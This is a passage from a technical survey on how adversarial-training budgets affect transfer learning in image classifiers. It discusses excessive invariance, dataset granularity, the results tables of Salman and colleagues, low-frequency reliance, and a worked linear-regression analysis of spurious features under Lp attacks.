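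Other replies question how useful separation is. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class, so a classifier that compares images by distance will misclassify it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether separation predicts the best perturbation size for training. The best size was less than a fifth of what the theory suggests on CIFAR-10, and about twice what it suggests on a two-dimensional toy dataset. Measuring distances between a new task's images would therefore help little in choosing a budget.

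### Excessive invariance

The one-pixel argument carries over to photographs more naturally through the second quantity, the smallest change that alters the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for an image x as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people would put x + δ in a different class

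A model that is robust at x with a budget above ε*(x) must give the altered image the original label, which is now wrong. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where the model's prediction changes but the true class does not. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance.

No single budget avoids both kinds of error, because L2 distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry gave a norm of 22. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible, so a model's prediction should change for the pineapple but not for the noise. Both norms are well above 5, the largest budget Salman and colleagues used, so their models are more likely to miss small markings than whole objects.

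Networks can be insensitive to class differences even without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They partly blamed the standard cross-entropy loss. A few months later, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported that adversarial training can make this insensitivity worse.

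Tramèr and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They altered MNIST images to resemble a different digit, using L-infinity changes of 0.3 or 0.4, and asked 40 people to label the results. An automated method changed the human label in 21% of cases at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand at 0.4, the label changed in 88% of cases. Among the images whose human label changed at 0.3, a standard network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 never agreed with it.

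An even starker case was a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label, even when the digit has visibly changed.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and those with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement, so the damage did not begin at a sharp threshold. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than a standard one on changes of 0.3 or more. The one-pixel example, in which nothing is lost until ε reaches δ/2, is therefore too simple. MNIST is also an extreme case, since it allows far larger budgets than ImageNet does. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks could be made strongly robust.

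A toy model in the same paper shows that ordinary test accuracy can hide excessive invariance. A core feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the true class. A spurious feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class in nearly all the collected data but only about half the time in the wider world. The classes are 1 apart in the core feature and 2 apart in the spurious one, so an L-infinity budget of 0.99 erases the difference in the core feature but not in the spurious one. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature scores almost perfectly on the collected data, even under attack. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a real feature of this kind, as it predicts an 8 fairly well.

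### Stable labels and stable features

The argument so far concerns a network's final predictions, but transfer learning replaces the layer that produces them. Adversarial training on ImageNet teaches a network to give the right ImageNet label to images near the training photographs. That objective doesn't require the network to give two new bird species identical features. Tramèr and colleagues likewise write that their argument "implies nothing about the model's feature layers".

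Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain the gap with linear maps. The largest singular value of a matrix limits how far a small change in the input can move the output. Whether the matrix erases anything depends on its smallest singular value and its null space, the set of inputs that it maps to zero. A map that returns (x₁, x₂) unchanged and one that returns (x₁, 0) have the same largest singular value, but only the second loses x₂. A network can therefore become less sensitive to input changes without ignoring any of them completely.

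A new linear layer can also magnify whatever difference remains. If the features of two classes differ by a vector d, a layer with weights c·d/‖d‖² separates their scores by c, however short d is. In the one-pixel dataset, all images of a class are identical, so any difference between the two classes' features would in principle allow perfect accuracy. But Salman and colleagues trained the new layer for 150 epochs with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so limits the magnification. Their example makes poor transfer plausible at large ε, but insensitivity alone does not imply poor transfer.

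In real datasets, images also vary within each class, and the new layer magnifies that variation too. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the features of two classes vary with standard deviation σ in each of the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's features, and the class averages are 2σ apart. A classifier that knew the direction of the difference would be right 84% of the time. If it has to estimate the direction by subtracting the averages of n training images per class, its accuracy is

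Φ( 2 / √(4 + 4096/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, this gives 82%. With 67, as in Aircraft, it gives 60%. If robust pretraining halved the distance between the averages without reducing the variation, the figures would fall to 64% and 53%. Real features do not vary equally in every direction, so these numbers are only illustrative. They do show that a smaller class difference hurts only if the variation within classes does not shrink with it, and that many training images can make up for part of the loss.

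Experiments on robust features give mixed evidence about whether small class differences survive. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to make their features match those of other images. A barely visible change was enough with a standard network, but a close match with an L2-robust network required a change much larger than the training budget. When they started from random noise with the robust network, the result resembled the target image, even for classes absent from training. Robust features evidently keep a lot of information about unfamiliar objects. But the reconstructions matched the targets' main visual features and were not exact, so a small detail such as a wing bar could still have been lost. The need for large changes also implies that small ones move robust features only a little way towards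 those of another image, which is a problem for classes that differ only slightly.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the features respond to a tiny change in the input. For a small budget, the largest change that an attacker can cause in the distribution of the features is roughly

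½ ε² λ₁

where λ₁ is the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. Keeping this quantity low reduces the Fisher information. One may still be able to reconstruct the image from the features, but noise more easily drowns out the details. The derivation assumes that adversarial training keeps the features stable, whereas the training objective asks only for stable predictions. It also constrains only the most sensitive direction, so it does not show that any particular marking disappears.

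Terzi and colleagues also found that robust networks gain more in fixed-feature transfer when the new task is further from the original one. A dataset's distance from ImageNet may therefore affect how much robust pretraining helps, regardless of how fine-grained its classes are.

### Measuring granularity

The calculation above compares the difference between classes with the variation inside them. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, built a measure on the same comparison. They represent each class by its medoid, the most central image in the class. For each image i, they rank all the medoids by distance and note the rank Rᵢ of the image's own class. With n images and k classes, granularity is

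1 − k/(n(k − 1)) · Σᵢ (1 − 1/Rᵢ)

The result is 1 if every image is closest to the medoid of its own class and 0 if every image is furthest from it. Low values indicate fine-grained classes.

Cui and colleagues chose this formula by comparing five candidates as they split the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 into 100 narrower ones, a few at a time. The formula's value fell smoothly as the classes became narrower. It also tracks the difficulty of transfer, with a correlation of 0.98 with fixed-feature accuracy across seven datasets and two pretraining datasets.

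The measure uses distances between features from a standard ImageNet network, not pixels, so it depends on the network. Dog breeds are coarser when measured with a network pretrained on ImageNet than with one pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but North American birds are finer. Lowering image resolution can also change which of two datasets counts as finer, which complicates any experiment that uses resolution as a stand-in for granularity.

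CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, is a standard fine-grained benchmark, but Cui and colleagues found 46 species in it that together are only as fine-grained as CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on each of three 50-species subsets: a fine one of similar birds, a coarse one of easily distinguished birds, and a random one. Then they used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction, and divided the L2 size of that change by the norm of the image.

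| CUB-200 subset | Average relative change needed | Accuracy after a five-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Coarse | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

The finer classes had margins less than half as large, as expected from the one-pixel argument. Comparing subsets of one dataset is a good design, because the photographs are of the same kind throughout. But the result is partly circular, because Cui and colleagues selected the species using features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and then measured the margins of the same kind of network. Species that overlap in its features will naturally lie close to its decision boundaries. The margins also measure the distance from an image to a standard network's decision boundary, which can be much smaller than the smallest change that would turn one species into another.

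*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar contrast between datasets. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 cut a standard network's accuracy on CUB from 81% to 31%. On Animals with Attributes, which has 50 broad classes of animals, accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 70.5%.

Gulshad and colleagues also concluded that networks are easier to make robust on the fine-grained dataset, which would count against the granularity explanation. But they seem to have misread their own measure. They describe it as the share of lost accuracy that adversarial training recovers, but their formula gives the share that it fails to recover. On Animals with Attributes, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 92.15%, which recovers 94% of the loss. They report the result for CUB, the fine-grained dataset, less clearly,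 but if the gain was 31 points, adversarial training recovered only about 62% of the loss there. Read this way, the result fits the idea that robustness is harder to achieve when classes differ in fine detail. Neither they nor Cui and colleagues tested this directly by transferring a robust ImageNet model to a fine-grained task.

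## How the best budget varies between datasets

Salman and colleagues published transfer accuracy for every dataset at every budget, which allows an indirect test of the granularity explanation. The table gives their fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50 in per cent, with datasets ordered by the budget that worked best.

| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Best ε (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
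| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 | 3 (94.77) |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 | 3 (79.43) |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 | 1 (41.83) |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.04 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 | 1 (91.07) |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 47.28 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 | 0.5 (47.28) |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 | 0.1 (49.19) |
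| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 81.21 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 | 0.05 (82.51) |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 64.23 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 | 0.05 (65.95) |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 | 0.03 (91.27) |
| DTD | 68.14 | 68.21 | 65.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 | 0.01 (70.21) |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 53.45 | 53.43 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 | 0.01 (54.82) |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 90.52 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 | 0 (91.28) |

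Large budgets help greatly only on the two CIFAR datasets. The results on Birdsnap and Pets fit the granularity explanation, since bird species and pet breeds differ in small details and accuracy on both datasets drops steeply at large budgets. On Pets, the error rate nearly doubles, from 9.1% at ε = 0 to 17.5% at ε = 3.

The choice of budget matters mainly when the network is frozen, because accuracy varies much less with ε in full-network transfer, where all the weights are updated. Raising ε from 0 to 5 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on Birdsnap by 17.4 points with fixed features, but by only 2.3 in full-network transfer. On Food the drop shrinks from 9.7 points to 0.8, and on CIFAR-100 the gain shrinks from 20.3 points to 1.4.

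### Noise in the curves

ResNet-50s trained at ε = 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 score 44.52%, 44.98%, 43.56% and 46.74% on Cars, although they should transfer almost equally well because these budgets allow only tiny changes to the images. The standard deviation across the four networks is between 1.0 and 1.3 points on Aircraft, Cars, DTD and Food, and smaller on Birdsnap and Pets.

Noise of this size inflates any gain that comes from picking the best of nine budgets. If nine networks were equally good and their scores varied at random, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.5 to 2 points on the four noisier datasets. The best robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one by 0.84 points on Birdsnap and by less than half a point on Food, Pets, Caltech-256 and SUN397, and chance could produce all of these gains. The two-point gain on DTD comes from a single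 network at ε = 0.01, and the next network, at ε = 0.03, does worse than the standard one.

Repeating the transfer stage with new random seeds does not remove chance variation from the ImageNet training run, which may be the larger source of noise. Salman and colleagues report two fixed-feature results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, 57.94% in one table and 55.57% in another. When they repeated only the transfer stage on the same images in a separate experiment, the ResNet-50 results varied by at most 0.12 points. The 2.37-point gap between the tables must therefore come from something else, perhaps a different ImageNet training run or different settings. At least one entry looks like a failure. On Cars, the WRN-50-4 trained at ε = 0.5 scores 38.77%, about ten points below the models trained at the next smaller and next larger ε.

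The network also affects which budget looks best. On each of the ten non-CIFAR datasets, Salman and colleagues report their best robust fixed-feature result with WRN-50-4, the widest network. Its results jump oddly at the smallest budget. On the three narrower networks, the best budget is 0.5 or 1 for Aircraft and between 0.1 and 0.5 for Cars.

Noise of this kind is too small to explain the climb on CIFAR or the losses at ε = 3 and above on most full-resolution datasets. The advantage of moderate budgets on Aircraft is also fairly secure, because ResNet-50 scores at least 41.5% at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, more than four points above the standard network.

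### Datasets that fit the granularity explanation badly

Caltech-256 (everyday objects), SUN397 (scenes) and DTD (textures) are not fine-grained in the usual sense, yet accuracy on all three is highest at tiny budgets. At ε = 1, ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 4.2 points on DTD, more than on Birdsnap or Pets. Caltech-101 also contains everyday objects, but at ε = 1 accuracy rises by 2.1 points on it and falls by 2.5 points on Caltech-256.

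One can defend the hypothesis here because Salman and colleagues define fine-grained datasets as those whose classes are close together in input space. Categories that seem broad to a person may still be separated by faint detail. Woven and knitted cloth, for example, differ mainly in small repeating patterns. But without an independent measurement of the distances between classes, this defence is circular, since any dataset on which a small budget works best could be called fine-grained once the results are known.

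Granularity does not easily explain the results on Aircraft. Cui and colleagues measured the granularity of seven datasets using features from several ImageNet networks. Aircraft was always the finest and Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds, the coarsest. If granularity in this sense set the best budget, large budgets should reduce performance most on Aircraft and least on a dataset of pet breeds. The results with ResNet-50 are closer to the reverse. At ε = 3, the robust network is still two points better than the standard network on Aircraft and more than eight points worse on Pets.

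This comparison is limited because its measure depends on what networks learn from ImageNet. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so networks trained on it separate dogs well, but it has few classes of aircraft. The differences in the table may instead reflect how closely each task resembles ImageNet. Large budgets reduce ImageNet accuracy, which should do most harm when the new task relies on the same distinctions as ImageNet. Terzi and colleagues' finding that robust networks gain more on tasks further from the original one is consistent with this explanation.

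Resemblance to ImageNet also fits the full-network results better than granularity does. Between ε = 0 and ε = 5, ResNet-50 loses 6.4 points on Caltech-256 and 5.4 on Pets, compared with 2.3 on Birdsnap, 1.9 on Aircraft and 1.7 on Cars. The 5.1-point loss on DTD fits less well. The amount of training data may also contribute, since Pets and DTD each have fewer than 4,000 training images from which the network can relearn what it lacks after pretraining.

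### Shrinking every dataset to CIFAR size

To test their hypothesis, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again to the input size of ImageNet networks, and repeated the transfer experiments. If large budgets work best for CIFAR because enlargement moves its classes further apart, they should also work best for the other datasets once their images have been reduced to the same resolution.

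With fixed features, they do. The table compares ResNet-50's accuracy on the original and the shrunken images.

| Dataset | Original, ε = 0 | Original, ε = 3 | Shrunken, ε = 0 | Shrunken, ε = 1 | Shrunken, ε = 3 | Best ε, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.32 | 15.87 | 25.89 | 28.59 | 3 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 23.08 | 22.98 | 1 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 87.43 | 56.55 | 76.89 | 78.86 | 3 |
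| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 58.93 | 59.79 | 3 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 40.34 | 13.16 | 23.19 | 24.19 | 3 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.78 | 43.83 | 5 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 86.49 | 66.65 | 77.23 | 78.31 | 3 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.16 | 46.45 | 3 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 70.16 | 69.43 | 1 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 49.30 | 23.62 | 32.37 | 33.90 | 3 |

The shift is large and consistent. An ε of 3 lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by 11 points with the original photographs but raised it by 9 with the shrunken ones. ResNet-18 shows the same pattern, with the best budget at 1 or 3 on every dataset except DTD. Salman and colleagues conclude that the curves now behave almost identically to those for CIFAR. That overstates the similarity for DTD, where the standard network and the best robust one differ in accuracy by only three points.

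The experiment shows that resolution strongly affects the best budget. It provides much weaker evidence about granularity, because the labels never changed. Birdsnap has 500 species before and after shrinking, and shrinking the pictures does not make telling them apart a coarser task. Cui and colleagues lowered the resolution of seven datasets and found that, by their measure, the classes became more fine-grained, because images of different classes became harder to tell apart. By that measure, shrinking should have made small budgets more attractive.

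### Does shrinking increase class separation?

The argument from enlargement is correct for datasets whose images start out small, such as CIFAR. But images in the other ten datasets start out large, and the network receives them at the same size with or without the shrinking step, so the relevant comparison is between a sharp photograph and a blurred copy of it.

Blurring cannot move two images further apart. Suppose shrinking replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average, and enlarging copies that average back into all 64 positions. If two images differ by d₁, …, d₆₄ within a block and the average difference is d̄, then

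64 · d̄² ≤ d₁² + … + d₆₄²

The left side is the squared L2 distance within the block after blurring, and the right side is the squared distance before. The two are equal only if the images differ by the same amount at every pixel of the block. If they differ by c along a one-pixel-wide stripe across the block, the distance falls from 2.8c to c. Salman and colleagues' code uses smoother interpolation instead of simple averages, but that also blurs. The distance between classes at the network's input therefore shrinks or stays the same in this experiment. If this distance alone set the best budget, it should have gone down.

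A weaker version of their argument still holds. Shrinking erases the faint markings that networks with large budgets tend to miss, so those networks are at less of a disadvantage, and the remaining class differences are too broad for a budget of 3 to hide. This would explain why large budgets stop doing harm on shrunken images, but not why they help so much. In the one-pixel example, a standard network classifies perfectly however close the classes are, so a robust network can at best match it, but on the shrunken Caltech-101 the robust network is 22 points ahead.

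The shrunken images still contain plenty of information about species and car models, so a lack of information does not explain the standard network's poor scores either. When Salman and colleagues updated all the weights, the standard ResNet-50 reached 52.28% on the shrunken Birdsnap and 74.84% on the shrunken Cars, both higher than the same network achieves on the full-resolution photographs with its features frozen. The frozen features of a network trained on sharp photographs extract this information poorly, and robust features extract it better.

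That favours a second explanation, that robust networks rely more on coarse patterns, which survive blurring. Shrinking the images cuts the standard network's accuracy on Pets from 90.92% to 53.98%, a loss of 37 points, compared with 13 points for the ε = 3 network. On Birdsnap, the standard network keeps 29% of its original accuracy and the ε = 3 network keeps 62%.

### Which frequencies robust networks use

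Researchers describe coarse and fine patterns in terms of spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves carry edges, fur and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high frequencies.

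Adversarial training has a plausible reason to favour low frequencies. With suitable scaling, the squared L2 size of a change equals the sum of its squared sizes at each frequency:

‖δ‖² = Σ |δ̂(f)|²

A change of a given size therefore uses the same amount of the budget at any frequency. But natural images vary most at low frequencies, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. As a result, an image usually lies furthest from a class boundary in those directions. A budget that erases the faint high-frequency differences between classes leaves most of the low-frequency ones intact. This is the one-pixel argument applied to frequencies, so the two explanations overlap in how they describe adversarial training. They differ on whether the sharpness of a dataset's images or the fineness of its labels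 determines the best budget.

The mechanism is only a tendency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and notes that earlier researchers had successfully attacked networks using low frequencies alone.

Tests on the networks of Salman and colleagues themselves support half of the low-frequency account strongly and the other half weakly. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, gave these networks filtered images from 16 broad ImageNet categories:

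| Network | Low-pass, ε = 0 | Low-pass, ε = 3 | High-pass, ε = 0 | High-pass, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.73 | 35.39 | 32.66 | 24.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.98 | 40.31 | 33.67 | 26.17 |
| WRN-50-2 | 40.62 | 41.02 | 34.92 | 28.36 |

All three robust networks do clearly worse than the standard networks when only fine detail remains. On blurred images, they do about as well, within two and a half points either way. Robust networks are much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so matching the standard networks on blurred ones is a relative strength. But it falls far short of the 9 to 22 points that ResNet-50 gains at ε = 3 on nearly all the shrunken datasets. The difference may come from the final layer, though this is a guess that nobody seems to have checked. In the filtering test, each network kept its original final layer, which had not been trained on blurred images.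 In the transfer experiment, the new final layer was trained on them and could learn to use whatever coarse information the features contained.

In a larger study with milder and more systematic filtering, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s, including the L2 and L-infinity series of Salman and colleagues. They kept or removed the lowest 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the spectrum and divided accuracy on the filtered images by accuracy on the originals. Adversarially trained networks could classify almost nothing from high frequencies alone, but this is no great handicap in itself, as even the best network recognised only 9% of images that way on average. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that depended more on low frequencies were less accurate on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet images. On drawings and other renditions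 of ImageNet objects, a moderate dependence worked best, much as transfer accuracy often peaks at a middle budget. But the adversarially trained networks differ only in their norm and budget, so the study cannot separate the effect of low-frequency reliance from anything else that changes with ε.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly with hybrid images, which combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They moved the dividing frequency until a network was equally likely to name either class. For seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this crossover lay at a lower frequency than for standard ones, so a small range of low frequencies was enough to decide the prediction. They found the same shift on ImageNet, but tested only two adversarially trained networks there. They also trained standard networks with a fixed layer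 that blurred the input. On CIFAR-10, the amount of blur accounted fairly well for how most of the adversarially trained networks performed on corrupted images. It accounted for less on ImageNet, so they suggested that some robust features of larger images are not low-frequency ones. This calls for caution here, because the datasets on which small budgets work best are the ones with large images.

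Studies of the networks' internal features found a similar pattern. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network were smoother and had more of their weight at low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* measured how individual units responded to striped patches of ten different frequencies. Units in robust networks had preferences closer to those of neurons in the monkey visual cortex than units in standard networks did.

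Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to grey, low-contrast images in one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band only one octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest). Standard networks were sensitive over a wider band, and in the ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues the band widened further as ε increased. At ε = 1 it spanned almost six octaves, the widest of the 76 networks in the study. This seems to contradict the findings above, because if robust networks ignored high frequencies, noise there should not disturb them.

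The low contrast of the test images probably explains much of the conflict, because robust networks perform poorly on such images. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, the ε = 3 ResNet-50 scored 32.12% on images with altered contrast, compared with 83.62% for the standard network. When low contrast has already reduced a network's accuracy, a little noise in any frequency band can push it below 50%, so the network's own band will look wide. When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the experiment and corrected for the accuracy lost to low contrast, the adversarially trained networks clustered among those with the narrowest bands. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) also found that adversarial training greatly reduces the damage done by high-frequency noise. Subramanian and colleagues regard their results as compatible with a reliance on low frequencies, since the band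 is centred on them. They also note that adding noise and filtering the image give different results even in people.

There is good evidence that robust networks make little use of fine detail, but it is less certain that they extract more from coarse patterns than standard networks do. The best evidence for this is the shrinking experiment, which is also the result that the low-frequency account is meant to explain.

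This account fits some of the awkward datasets better than granularity does. Textures consist largely of fine repeating patterns, so a network that neglects high frequencies should do badly on DTD, even if its categories look distinct to people. Once shrinking the images has destroyed the texture, little coarse structure remains for robust features to use, which would explain why DTD's curve stays nearly flat. The account doesn't obviously explain why Aircraft does best with larger budgets than Birdsnap, unless the differences in wings and engines are broader than those in plumage.

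### Coarse and fine labels on the same images

A better test would keep the images the same and change only the labels. CIFAR-100 already has both 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones, and for full-resolution photographs, bird species could be merged into families. The pretrained weights are public, so the experiment only requires training a new final layer for each budget and each set of labels. The best budget should rise as the classes become broader if the fineness of the labels matters, and stay the same if only the sharpness of the images does.

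Merging classes also makes a task easier and gives each class more training images, so the experiment needs a control. One could merge the same species at random into groups that match the families in size. The number of classes and of images per class would then be the same, but a classifier would still have to separate near-identical sparrows that ended up in different groups. If the best budget rose for families but not for random groups, that would be strong evidence for the granularity explanation.

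A companion experiment would test the low-frequency account by pretraining standard networks on blurred ImageNet images, much as Li and colleagues did with their blurring layer, and then transferring them to the shrunken datasets. If these networks performed as well as the robust ones, a preference for coarse patterns would be enough to explain the gains, and adversarial training would be only one way to produce that preference.

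No published study appears to have run either experiment across perturbation budgets, but existing tables allow two rough comparisons at a fixed resolution. CIFAR-100 has finer classes than CIFAR-10 and images of the same size, yet ResNet-50 does best at ε = 3 on both. Some of the small differences among the shrunken datasets are consistent with an effect of granularity. When ε rises from 1 to 3, ResNet-18 loses four points on Pets and one on Birdsnap but gains slightly on SUN397. Aircraft is again an exception, with a gain of 1.7 points. Granularity may therefore have some influence when resolution is equal, but its effect is much smaller than that of resolution.

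The experiments closest to the missing one vary the pretraining labels and involve no adversarial budgets. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that networks pretrained on the narrowest labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, transfer better to the standard 1,000 classes than networks pretrained on broader labels. It also proves, for a simplified model of the data, that networks trained on broad labels learn only the common, easily learned features, while those trained on narrow labels also learn rarer ones. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) reports that merging ImageNet's labels, or the 5,089 classes of the wildlife collection iNaturalist, into broader groups generally made the adapted networks less robust to natural shifts in the data, though pretraining with just five broad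 ImageNet classes still beat training from scratch.

These findings suggest another way a large budget could hurt fine-grained transfer. If adversarial training at ε = 3 leaves a network unable to separate similar ImageNet classes, the network may learn little more from those narrow labels than it would from broad ones. Comparing robust networks pretrained on narrow and broad labels at each budget would test this, but that experiment is also missing.

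## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

The perturbation budget also affects how much a model relies on core versus spurious features. When a core feature predicts the label well, a model gains little in ordinary training from also using a spurious feature correlated with it. Adversarial training can make the spurious feature more useful, because an attacker with a limited budget may do less damage to a prediction based on several features than to one based on a single feature. Moayeri and colleagues made this argument precise for linear regression, where the adversarial loss has an exact formula.

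### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Let X be a list of features that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and may be correlated with one another. The quantity to predict is

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

where the angle brackets mean "multiply each feature by its weight and add up", and W is independent Gaussian noise. The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature. A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩ and makes the error e = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩.

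An attacker who changes the features by δ moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. If the attacker's budget limits the Lp norm of δ to ε, Hölder's inequality says that the prediction can move by at most ε·‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ achieves this. The attacker can always choose the sign that makes the error worse, so the largest squared error is

( |e| + ε·‖θ‖q )²

The norm of the weights is called the dual of the attack norm. For an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. For an L2 attack it is also the L2 norm, and for an L-infinity attack it is the sum of the absolute weights.

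Multiplying out and averaging over the data gives

E[e²] + 2ε·‖θ‖q·E|e| + ε²·‖θ‖q²

The error e is Gaussian with mean zero. If σ² is its variance, which is also the ordinary squared error, then E|e| = c₁σ with c₁² = 2/π, so c₁ is about 0.80. Writing c₂ = 1 − c₁², one can complete the square:

adversarial loss = c₂·σ² + ( c₁σ + ε·‖θ‖q )²

A model can therefore reduce the adversarial loss by accepting a larger ordinary error in return for a smaller norm.

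*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) analyzes the L2 case with independent features. In that case, the best weights are the true weights divided by a number greater than 1, so every weight shrinks and irrelevant features get no weight. Putting weight on a spurious feature helps only if that feature is correlated with the core features. The later analysis by Moayeri and colleagues allows such correlations and any Lp norm.

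### A worked example with two features

Suppose a core feature C and a spurious feature S each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is C plus noise of variance 0.01. One model puts a weight of 1 on C and ignores S. Its error is the noise, so σ² = 0.01. Another model puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature. Its error is (C − S)/2 plus the noise, so σ² = 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 1.8) + 0.01 = 0.06, six times as large.

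Under an L2 attack, the norm of the weights is 1 for the core-only model and √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 for the even split. At ε = 1, the adversarial losses are

core only: 0.363 × 0.01 + (0.798 × 0.1 + 1)² = 1.17

even split: 0.363 × 0.06 + (0.798 × 0.245 + 0.707)² = 0.84

The even split wins despite its larger ordinary error. The table gives the same comparison for all three attack norms.

| Attack | Norm of weights, core only | Norm of weights, even split | Loss at ε = 0.1, core only | Loss at ε = 0.1, even split | Loss at ε = 1, core only | Loss at ε = 1, even split |
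|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.093 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.109 | 1.17 | 1.45 |

At ε = 0.1, the core-only model performs best under every norm. The even split performs better than the core-only model once the budget exceeds about 0.28 under L1 or 0.45 under L2. It never does under L-infinity, because its weights have the same dual norm as the core-only model's and its ordinary error is larger.

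The difference comes from what each budget lets the attacker do. With an L2 budget of 1, an attacker can shift one feature by 1 or both by 0.71. The even split's prediction then moves by only 0.71 when both features shift, while the core-only prediction moves by 1 when C alone shifts. An L1 budget of 1 is more restrictive, allowing a shift of only 0.5 in each feature if both shift equally. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker shift both features by the full amount, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses the whole budget on them and leaves the spurious ones intact, so the model benefits from using the spurious ones too.

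### The best weights under each norm

The table compares only two models, and neither is the best available. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.01 at any budget, so at ε = 1 it has a lower loss than the core-only model under every norm, and a lower loss than the even split under L-infinity.

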